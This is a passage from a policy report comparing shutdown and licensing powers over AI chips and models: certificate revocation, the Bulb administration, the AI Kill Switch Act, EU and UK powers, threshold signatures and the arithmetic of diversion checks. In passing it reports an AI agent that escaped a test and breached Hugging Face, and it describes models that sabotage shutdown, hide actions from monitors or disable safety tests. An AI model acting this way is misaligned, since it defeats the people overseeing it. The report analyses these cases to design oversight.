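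For chips, the nearest equivalent to a capital ratio is the share of a licence holder's chips that it can account for. For example, a data centre missing 1 per cent of its chips might be barred from buying more, and one missing 5 per cent might have to admit inspectors within days. This indicator also lags, because a smuggled chip may be running in China by the time anyone notices it is missing. Unusual power use or an unexplained new customer would give earlier warning but more false alarms. GAO describes the same trade-off for banks, where a sensitive trigger catches most troubled banks but also burdens healthy ones.

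Hosted models have no comparable number. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with other companies comes closest, but it measures how weak a safeguard is, not how far the provider has complied with its licence.

Two features of the banking law are worth copying anyway. It requires an official who wants to delay to explain why, which would be useful when a large cluster has missing chips and a politically powerful owner. And when a bank failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, the agency's inspector general must report on how the agency supervised the bank and what it should change. The public can request that report. A similar duty could have required Commerce to explain its handling of the June shutdown.

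### Why browsers ignored a missing answer

Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates to websites. If somebody steals a site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but browsers still need to receive notice of the revocation.

For many years, browsers could check a certificate directly with the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sent a query as it connected to a site, and the authority's server replied that the certificate was good or revoked. If no reply came, the browser usually connected anyway, a form of failing open that engineers call soft-fail. According to heise's *Schedule published*, the authorities' servers had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable. If browsers had failed closed, refusing to connect without a reply, a fault at one authority could have made every site that used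 its certificates unreachable.

The drawback was that the check offered little protection against a capable attacker. An attacker who can intercept a user's connection and impersonate a bank's website can usually also block the query to the certificate authority. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the stolen certificate. In *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Helme cites his own earlier demonstration that revocation checking was "pointless". The total harm is hard to estimate because victims would see no error message.

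Engineers tried to let individual sites choose the stricter rule. With "stapling", the website itself fetched a recent signed answer from the authority and passed it to the browser. A site could add an instruction, called Must-Staple, for browsers to refuse the connection if that answer was missing. But as Helme explains, few site owners wanted their sites' availability to depend on a server they didn't control. Hospitals would probably feel the same way about a chip licence that fails closed.

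Live checks were also expensive to run. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, handled about 340 billion queries a month at their peak in 2025. Each query also revealed to the authority which site somebody at a particular internet address was visiting. A chip licence server that required constant contact would similarly reveal to its operator when each data centre was busy.

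The industry has been moving away from these checks. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to stop requiring authorities to run OCSP servers (zhullyb, 2025, *How's Mozilla CRLite going now*). Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, which a browser can check without revealing which site its user wants to visit.

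Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the need for revocation because a stolen certificate expires sooner. The maximum for a new public certificate has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by 2029. Let's Encrypt planned to offer 45-day certificates from May 2026 (de Wet, *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*). Site owners can also choose certificates that last about six days. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and browsers never learn of the revocation, he can use the certificate for an average of 100 days at the 200-day limit, 24 days at the 47-day limit and three days with a six-day certificate.

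Renewing that often is practical only if it is automated. In the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a user who objected to checking every week whether renewal had failed was told that his method would not work under the shorter limits.

This is the strongest precedent for expiring chip licences, and Petrie's example licence of 6.8 days lasts about as long as the shortest certificates. But issuing certificates is easier to automate, because an authority's software only has to confirm that the applicant controls a web address. A chip regulator may have to find out who is using the chips and for what. A website owner can also switch to another authority if one breaks down, while a chip might accept licences from only one issuer.

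Expiry is also less drastic on the web. When a certificate expires, the browser shows a warning that the user can often dismiss, and the website's computers keep running, whereas Petrie's chip would stop. But soft-fail would protect even less on chips than it did on the web, because a smuggler wants the chip's check to fail without consequences, while most people want their browser to catch a fake website.

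### How Bulb's customers kept their electricity

Special administration is a British procedure for utilities that fail. A court-appointed administrator takes control of the company and must keep supplying its customers until the business recovers, finds a buyer or transfers them elsewhere. This administrator must put continuity of supply first, whereas an ordinary administrator mainly serves the company's creditors, who may do better if it stops trading.

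Bulb Energy was the first energy supplier to go through it. National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) describes what happened:

1. In November 2021, Bulb announced that it could no longer trade. The energy regulator, Ofgem, normally moves a failed supplier's customers quickly to a rival, but Bulb had 1.5 million, and officials doubted that the market could absorb more than a million at once.
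2. With the government's consent, Ofgem applied to the High Court, which appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo.
3. The government lent Bulb money, and the administrators took over its operational decisions while it carried on supplying customers.
4. Bankers contacted 77 potential buyers. Only one, Octopus Energy, made a final bid.
5. In December 2022, a court-approved scheme transferred the customers to a new company, which Octopus immediately bought.

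The procedure worked well for customers but was expensive. Bulb maintained normal service throughout, and the charity Citizens Advice reported no significant changes. As of January 2023, the administrators expected taxpayers to have put in £3.02 billion by the end of March, mostly for energy, and Octopus to repay £2.96 billion. Advisers' fees had by then reached £52.7 million. A UK Parliament committee reported that by May 2023 the estimated repayment had fallen to £2.8 billion, and that the government intended to recover the remaining shortfall from energy consumers.

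It helped that officials had rehearsed the failure of a large supplier between 2018 and 2020 and written a handbook with templates for the court application and the funding agreement. But the handbook did not settle how an administrator should buy energy. Against Ofgem's advice, the government told Teneo to buy mostly at the next day's price instead of fixing prices in advance. Prices later fell, and the decision saved an estimated £240.7 million, though it could easily have cost as much.

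Bulb had run out of money rather than broken its licence, but the same method could protect customers from the consequences of an owner's misconduct. If a data centre's managers had knowingly rented chips to a banned company, an administrator could remove that customer and keep the machines running for the hospitals that shared them. The buildings, chips and most of the staff would stay in place, and another data-centre company could eventually take over.

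### What makes AI harder?

A model would be much harder to hand over than an electricity supply. Electricity is the same whichever company supplies it, but a hospital that switches to a rival's model has to test the new model on its own scans. Another company could run the original model only if it received the weights, the software around them and the safeguards. Each additional copy of the weights would also give thieves another target. It would usually be better to leave the model with the staff who already run it and put an administrator in charge of them.

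Even that works only if the owner is the problem. If the model is dangerous because its safeguards have failed, the danger continues for as long as an administrator keeps supplying it. The administrator could limit the model to a few trusted users or a few tasks, provided the provider had built the means to do so.

Every remedy has greater drawbacks when there are only a few leading AI companies. Bulb found only one buyer after 77 parties were approached, and the sale raised the six largest suppliers' share of the household electricity market from 82.8 to 87.8 per cent. A leading AI provider would probably have fewer credible buyers, most of them direct competitors.

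AI can also cause harm much faster than these methods can respond. The table shows what share of a 10^25-operation training run the 10,000-chip training cluster and the 16-chip hospital from earlier sections could each complete during some of these methods' delays. The row for the enforcement pyramid assumes that each of the four steps before suspension takes a week.

| Delay | Days | 10,000-chip cluster | 16-chip hospital |
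|---|---|---|---|
| Six-day web certificate expires | 6 | 21% | 0.03% |
| Enforcement pyramid reaches suspension | 28 | 96% | 0.15% |
| Weak bank submits its recovery plan | 45 | 154% | 0.25% |
| 47-day web certificate expires | 47 | 161% | 0.26% |
| Regulator must act on the weakest banks | 90 | 308% | 0.5% |

All of these delays would be tolerable in the hospital's case. In the cluster's case, only the six-day expiry would stop a large training run well before it finished, and a regulator using a pyramid would have to start near the top. Misuse of a hosted model can happen even faster, because an attacker may need only one answer.

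All four methods are weaker across national borders. A regulator cannot easily fine or prosecute a company with no staff or assets in its country, and a British court could not appoint an administrator to run an American AI provider. The court could appoint one to run the provider's British subsidiary, but the subsidiary might have neither the model weights nor the chips. British hospitals would then depend on an American administrator, whose duty to maintain supply might cover only American customers.

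## Who may order a restriction or shutdown, and what limits that power?

When Bulb failed, the energy regulator had to go to court before anyone could take control of the company. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let a cabinet secretary, without a judge's approval, order an AI company to shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

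### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only large commercial providers. It covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers the system's operator if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. That is about seven times the threshold for the EU's extra duties, and the 10,000-chip training cluster would need about seven months to perform that many operations.

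Homeland Security would have to revisit these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so what the bill covers could change quickly. Rep. Ted Lieu believes the bill as written would not affect models that anyone can download, according to his office.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
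- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
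- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

A failed licence check is not on the list, so the secretary could not use this power against a data centre with missing chips or a provider with an unlicensed foreign customer. The last item on the list is very broad because it requires no harm. A coding agent that switched off an inconvenient safety test might qualify. It is unclear whether a jailbroken model would, because it pursues a goal that its user intended but its developer did not.

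The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption might not protect OpenAI, because the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as happening in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's systems has left that environment. The possible exclusion of unreleased models is a more serious gap, since a company's most capable model is often one it does not yet sell.

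Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is very slow for an incident that may have killed ten people. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an order could still profit if the model brought in more than the maximum fine of $7.3 billion a year, leaving aside running costs. But Homeland Security could also ask the attorney general to sue, and few companies would defy a court order.

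The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January, which looks unlikely while it is still in committee. If it lapses, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, so the bill's prospects there should improve.

### What the emergency clause leaves out

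Some press accounts describe a gentler bill than the one Lieu and Moran wrote. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists cutting a system's computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities companies would have to maintain, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) includes throttling. A short Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, mentions neither graduated measures nor the danger of disrupting essential services.

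The text lists throttling and disabling a capability only as matters that the secretary "shall consider" when writing the rules. The same paragraph lists moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". The secretary could consider all of this and still require only the four abilities listed above, the mildest of which is suspending an account or a pattern of use.

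A separate emergency clause, which does not mention critical infrastructure, lets the secretary order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Suppose the 40 hospitals from the earlier example use a general model to summarise scan reports, and the model has hidden its actions from a monitoring system. The incident is grave, so a full shutdown could be proportionate whether or not hospitals used the model, because the test covers only the danger from the AI and not the harm done by removing it.

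An official could still take the hospitals into account. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to protect critical infrastructure, and a court might well find it unreasonable to ignore such an obvious consequence. But the bill requires consultation only with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom tracks hospital staffing. Providers would have to tell users about an order "to the extent practicable", but only after the secretary had issued it.

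A short amendment could close most of the gap by requiring that an order also be proportionate to the harm it would do to essential services, and that it leave time for a fallback unless waiting would be more dangerous. The bill's heading uses the term "deployment corrections" from O'Brien and colleagues, who made fallback planning a central part of their proposal.

### How would an appeal work?

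An order would take effect while the company appealed. If the secretary issued one at noon on a Monday, these steps would follow.

1. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, and the 40 hospitals lose their summaries.
2. It has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider.
3. If it asks at the last moment, the secretary has until noon the following Monday to answer. If no answer comes, the law treats the request as refused.
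4. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, as long as it files within 60 days of the order.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense when a model is resisting control, because any company could otherwise delay the order for a week by appealing. The weakness is that the same person issues the order and reconsiders it. The bill does not seem to require a company to finish this stage before going to court, but it sets no deadline for the judges either.

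The bill gives a right of appeal only to the covered company, so the hospitals would have none. A provider that wants the government's goodwill may decide not to contest an order, as Anthropic did in June, when a customer sued instead. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so an order could remain in force after the company has fixed the fault.

### Powers in Europe and Britain

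The European Union already has a comparable power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, when "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allowed enforcement from 2 August 2026.

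The European procedure has more intermediate steps than the American bill. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. This procedure is reasonable for an unsafe product, but it would be too slow for the 10,000-chip cluster.

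Article 93 does not mention hospitals or grids either. A court would apply EU law's general principle of proportionality, but the article does not require officials to find out who depends on a model before they recall it.

In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the British Labour MP Sobel (2026) proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let ministers make rules giving themselves power to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise a network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

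The amendment therefore treats essential services as a reason to order a shutdown but not as a reason to refrain from one, even though shutting down a data centre that runs many hospital systems might itself cause large-scale disruption.

In other ways, Sobel's amendment is more careful than the American bill. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The High Court could cancel a requirement or order compensation, but only when ministers had used the powers meant for operators they suspected of breaking the rules. A company that obeyed a shutdown direction at once would apparently have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

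The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea in September. Ministers argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a repost of a BBC report.

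That argument is good for a dangerous model running in Virginia, which could attack British networks whatever a British minister ordered. It is much weaker for a British data centre that rents chips to a banned company, because switching those chips off would end the breach. Ministers do not seem to have ruled out narrower powers. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

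The government has since proposed its own clause. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller describes in *Cyber security* an AI clause that MPs debated in November. It would let the government gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what it would capture, the minister said he might have to reply in writing. The bill had still not become law at the beginning of December.

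British ministers also worry that AI companies would stay away. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the leading models if it forced developers to accept independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. The figures support the general worry but are weak evidence about the effect of shutdown powers, which Britain does not have.

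| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | UK secretary of state |
| Ground for acting | A covered incident has occurred | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Reasonable belief that AI helped cause a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| Hearing beforehand | None required | Normally ten working days | None required |
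| Weighing harm to dependent services | When writing rules, not when giving orders | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Date on which an order lapses | None | None | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | In a House committee | In force | Ministers reject the idea |

### Approval before release

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two other American proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

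Neither was law on 4 December. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so they could not apply before mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January.

Approval before release has a large advantage for essential services, because refusing a model that no hospital depends on yet interrupts nobody. Refusal does delay access to something better. However, a regulator may learn of a danger only after release, as the government said it did with Fable 5, so an approval system would still need rules for withdrawing a model already in use.

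### Does a mandated switch create a new weakness?

Security engineers have long objected to building in controls for governments because attackers may end up using them. Nvidia's 2025 statement against kill switches draws on the history of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it so that officials could decrypt a conversation when they had legal authority. The government split each chip's key into two halves and gave them to two different agencies.

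In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The chip sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the block was genuine. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try fake blocks until one passed, which gave the user strong encryption that the government could not read. Few people outside government wanted the chip, and officials gave up on it within a few years.

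The Clipper Chip is a useful precedent, but it supports a slightly different conclusion from Nvidia's. The flaw Blaze found let owners escape the control, as a smuggler would try to do with a licensed chip, but did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The case is therefore better evidence that such controls are hard to enforce, and that customers dislike them, than that outsiders will take them over.

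That dislike has already caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. No law required such features, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but a proposal in the US was enough to provide one.

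### Switches in chips and controls at providers

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, mostly with controls they already have. The Act would not put a switch in any chip, and Anadolu Agency notes that it would give Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers. Anthropic did not need a law to be able to disable two models on the evening it received the June directive. An attacker who wanted to cause such an outage would already be trying to break into the company's existing controls.

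A person at the provider can also telephone the department to confirm that an order is real. Sobel's amendment would require secure channels for ministers' instructions. This is sensible because a forged shutdown order would be an easy way to attack a hospital. The regular exercises should include a few forged orders.

A switch inside a chip gives a new outside party power over a machine that would otherwise work without that party's involvement. The danger depends on the design. If chips obey a stop signal, as in Forzani's circuit, a thief who stole the signalling key could stop any chip he could reach. In Petrie's expiring-licence scheme, a thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, which would defeat the controls but wouldn't shut down anyone's chips.

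Each licence in Petrie's scheme needs a higher serial number than the last. A thief who could forge a licence and load it onto a hospital's chip could therefore use the highest possible number, and the chip would then reject every genuine licence. To prevent this, chips should refuse any number that jumps too far ahead.

Faults are also easier to repair at a provider, whose engineers can correct software on their own servers within hours. A flaw in chip firmware lasts until each owner installs an update, and a flaw in the circuits lasts as long as the chip. Nvidia makes a similar distinction in its statement, accepting optional software that the user controls but objecting to switches built into hardware.

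So the security objection is strong against chips that obey remote stop signals, moderate against expiring licences and fairly weak against provider-run controls. Unfortunately, provider-run controls are the safest of the three but also cover the least, because a provider cannot stop a downloaded model or a hostile owner who runs his own chips.

### What could a government do with the power?

Provider-run controls do much less to address the fear of political abuse. Any government that can give orders to a provider can cut off the provider's customers, including those abroad, as Nayara found when Microsoft suspended its email. ITPro reported concerns in Britain that a domestic kill switch would leave companies as reliant as before on foreign technology. Smith says Britain has no developer of general-purpose models comparable to those in the US and China.

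European customers already face this risk, whether or not Congress passes Lieu's bill. The bill might reduce it slightly, because it specifies the grounds for an order and requires a report to Congress, neither of which applied to the June directive. But it would leave the Commerce Department's export-control powers as they are, so an administration could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter under those powers. Limits on emergency orders will therefore have little effect unless Congress applies them to every power that can be used for the same purpose.

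Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency quickly. He also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. His warning about misuse is plausible, given what happened in June. But the false-baseline objection applies to almost any safety rule, and companies shouldn't be competing over something as basic as the ability to switch a model off.

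Supporters think the power would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compares it to brakes, which let cars go fast. But drivers control their own brakes, whereas someone other than the user could order a model restricted or shut down. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model will want to know who could do this, and on what grounds.

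### Who should hold the signing keys?

For digital licences, the most direct protection against misuse is to require several organisations to sign jointly. With a threshold signature, each of *n* organisations holds a share of the signing key and none ever has the whole key, but any *k* of them can together produce a valid licence. The chip checks one ordinary signature and needs no extra memory.

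Requiring more signatures protects against forgery, but it can make an abusive shutdown easier, because holders can stop a chip by refusing to sign its renewal. If *k* of the *n* holders must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block the renewal. The table below shows the effect of different arrangements, assuming that each holder is independently unreachable 1 per cent of the time.

| Signatures needed | Shares a thief must steal | Refusals that stop a chip | Time when nobody can issue a licence |
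|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |

Requiring all three signatures gives each holder a veto over every hospital and makes outages three times as common as with a single issuer. Requiring two of three is much better. A sensible starting point is to require *k* of *n* signatures with *n* = 2*k* − 1, which protects equally against forgery and abusive refusal. Real outages will be more common than the table shows, because holders may use the same software or cloud provider.

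The key holders also have to be independent of each other. The two agencies that each held half of a Clipper Chip's key were both in the executive branch, so one president could direct both. An American regulator and an American chip maker would have a similar problem, since the government could order the chip maker to refuse. A European hospital would be better protected if the holders were an American regulator, a European regulator and an organisation in a third country. The American government could not then stop the hospital's chips on its own, and a European government could not keep a smuggler's chips running on its own.

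The US might not accept this, because it could no longer act alone against chips it had exported. It could keep sole control over licences for large clusters and share control over licences for small, essential users. That would remove much of the fear abroad, and the US would give up little control.

People cannot approve each licence by hand when a million chips need one every week. Each key holder would run a server that signed licences automatically unless the holder's rules blocked it, and would keep a master key offline to replace the server's key if it was stolen. Staff should need a colleague's approval to change the rules, because otherwise one corrupt employee could do as much damage as a corrupt agency.

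### Grounds, deadlines and silence

Publishing the grounds for an order in advance lets companies prepare and lets judges check whether officials followed their own rules. Lieu's bill sets out the grounds for starting a shutdown fairly well, but not those for ending one. An order should state what the provider must show before it can restore the model, such as a repaired safeguard that named testers have tried to defeat. Officials can disclose this standard while keeping the details of an attack secret.

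Emergency orders should also lapse unless somebody renews them. In American federal courts, a restraining order that a judge grants without hearing the other side expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason. Under the same limit, the June directive would have expired on 26 June unless Commerce had renewed it and explained why.

An order could lapse because an official is on holiday, allowing a harmful model to return. The agency should have to schedule its decision on renewal several days before the order expires, and name a deputy who can make that decision.

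Digital licences have the reverse problem, because an agency could shut down a company it disliked by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to challenge. The law should treat silence as a refusal after a fixed time, perhaps two days, so that the holder can appeal. For a listed hospital, it could go further and require the issuer to keep issuing short licences automatically until somebody signs a refusal with reasons. Lieu's bill also treats the secretary's silence as a refusal, which at least gives the company a decision to challenge in court.

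### Review by somebody else

An appeal helps a hospital only if it is decided before the hospital's fallback fails. The reviewer should be independent of the official who gave the order, able to read classified evidence, and available within a day or two. A small panel of judges on a rota could do this. Both the hospital and the provider should have the right to speak, because the provider may not know how an outage affects patients.

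The panel could suspend only part of the order. For example, it could keep the model off for the public but restore it to listed hospitals for a single task, as long as the provider could separate the hospitals' access from the public's. Lieu's bill does not provide for this, but it does not appear to prevent it. The default matters most in the first few hours, before any judge has read the papers. During that time, listed essential users should keep a limited service unless the secretary certifies that even this would be dangerous, as it would be if the model were attacking the hospitals' own networks.

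Compensation for losses would give officials another reason to be careful. Sobel's amendment mentions it, but the American bill does not. But an agency that has to pay for its mistakes may hesitate when it should act, so it seems better to compensate only when an order was unreasonable, rather than whenever one proves unnecessary.

### A record of refusals

Officials are more likely to abuse a power when nobody can see how they use it. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress on each emergency order, but sets no deadline and exempts companies' nonpublic information from disclosure laws. So outsiders could have trouble finding out how often the government had used the power and whether it had treated similar companies alike.

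Digital licences would make a better record possible, although refusals are awkward to record. An issuer that wants to hide a refusal can simply leave it out. The solution is to record applications:

1. The holder applies for a renewal, and the issuer's server immediately returns a signed receipt with the time on it.
2. The server adds the receipt to a log that outside auditors copy, so nobody can later delete an entry unnoticed.
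3. When the issuer grants the licence, it adds that to the log.
4. If two days pass without a licence, the log shows a refusal, and the issuer has to add a reason.

If the server is down or does not respond to the application, the licence holder will not get a receipt, so holders should be able to apply through any of the organisations that share the key. Public entries could use code numbers instead of names, because a list of hospitals with expiring licences would help an attacker.

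Such a log would show how many refusals the issuer later reversed, how long the holders waited, and whether one company's applications kept taking ten times as long as its competitors'.

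## How should a regulator choose between the three responses?

An official who can shut down a system needs to know how likely it is that the licence holder broke a condition, and how much harm each response would prevent or cause. Simple arithmetic helps estimate both. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the figures in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

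### How many flagged chips are really diverted?

Suppose a regulator oversees 100,000 exported chips, and smugglers have diverted 500 of them. A location check catches 95 per cent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

1. The check flags 475 of the 500 diverted chips and misses 25.
2. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 chips that are where they should be.
3. That makes 1,470 flagged chips, of which 475, or about 32 per cent, are diverted.

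So about two-thirds of the chips flagged by this seemingly excellent check have not been diverted. Undiverted chips outnumber diverted ones by 199 to 1, so the 1 per cent of them that the check wrongly flags outnumber the 95 per cent of diverted chips that it catches. Statisticians call the share of diverted chips among all chips the base rate.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the same problem in security screening. If 10,000 criminal suspects take a lie-detector test and half are guilty, 2 to 17 per cent of those who fail are innocent, depending on how strict the test is. That share rises to between 95 and 99.5 per cent if the same test is given to 10,000 security staff, ten of whom are spies. The Council found that the base rate (the share of people tested who are guilty) affected the number of false alarms far more than the test's accuracy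 did.

It also cites a commission on FBI security, which reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases that left officers in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The commission recommended that nobody suffer for a polygraph result alone. A regulator should be just as reluctant to shut down an essential service because of one failed location check.

The true base rate of chip diversion is unknown. By the estimate cited earlier, smugglers may have moved about 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be roughly 2 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. At that rate, about two-thirds of flagged chips would have been diverted.

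The 1 per cent false-alarm rate could easily be too low, because congested networks also delay honest chips' replies. If the check wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest chips, only 9 per cent of flagged chips would actually have been diverted. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for methods that detect AI training from power use. Regulators should therefore run any new check for several months without penalties, investigate a random sample of the chips that fail, and publish the results.

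### Requiring two of three checks to fail

Voting among three checks, as chemical plants do with sensors, can remove most false alarms. Suppose the regulator flags a chip only if it fails at least two of the three checks suggested earlier: licence renewal, location query and inspection record. If the checks are independent and a chip has a chance *r* of failing each one, its chance of failing at least two is

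3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³

For a diverted chip, *r* is 0.95 and the chance of a flag is 99.3 per cent, so the regulator flags about 496 of the 500. For an honest chip, *r* is 0.01 and the chance is 0.03 per cent, so the regulator flags about 30 honest chips instead of 995. About 94 per cent of the flagged chips are now diverted.

The table shows how both methods perform at other base rates.

| Share of all chips diverted (illustrative) | Share of flagged chips diverted, one check | Share of flagged chips diverted, two of three checks |
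|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 94% |
| 2% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% | Over 99% |

The last row might describe chips sold by a reseller already under investigation. One failed check is much stronger evidence against those chips than against chips picked at random, so the regulator should consider a holder's history before choosing a response.

Running three checks on every chip is expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) instead recommends a layered approach, in which signal-delay checks run all the time and inspectors follow up anomalies by video or in person. In the example, a second independent check of the 1,470 flagged chips, with the same error rates, would leave 461 suspects, of which 451 (about 98 per cent) would be diverted chips. Layering needs 1,470 extra checks instead of 200,000, but it misses 49 diverted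 chips instead of about four. It still seems the better choice for an agency as short of staff as BIS.

One of their suggestions would make a particularly good second check. The regulator picks a chip by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who secretly kept the chip in Shenzhen would struggle to get it to the embassy in Singapore in time. If the chip arrives late or shows signs of tampering, inspectors investigate further or visit the site.

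Data centres already replace broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors in which technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The hospital with 16 chips would lose 6 per cent of its capacity while one was away, so their proposal that BIS lend spare chips matters more to small users than to large ones. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

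### Why shared faults destroy the gain

The 94 per cent figure assumes that an honest chip fails each check independently. Failures with a common cause make the vote less reliable, as they do in a chemical plant. For example, one bad record in a chip registry could make an honest chip fail both the location query and the inspection.

Suppose each check still wrongly flags 1 per cent of chips that have not been diverted, but some of these false alarms have a shared cause that makes all three checks flag the same chip. If shared causes account for a tenth of false alarms, the share of flagged chips that have been diverted falls from 94 to 80 per cent. If they account for half, it falls to 50 per cent. If they account for all of them, it falls to 33 per cent, and the two extra checks add almost nothing.

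A single accident can do as much damage. If a digger cuts the cable to a data centre with 2,000 chips that have not been diverted, all of them fail the renewal and the location query at once. The regulator then has about 2,500 flagged chips, of which only a fifth have been diverted.

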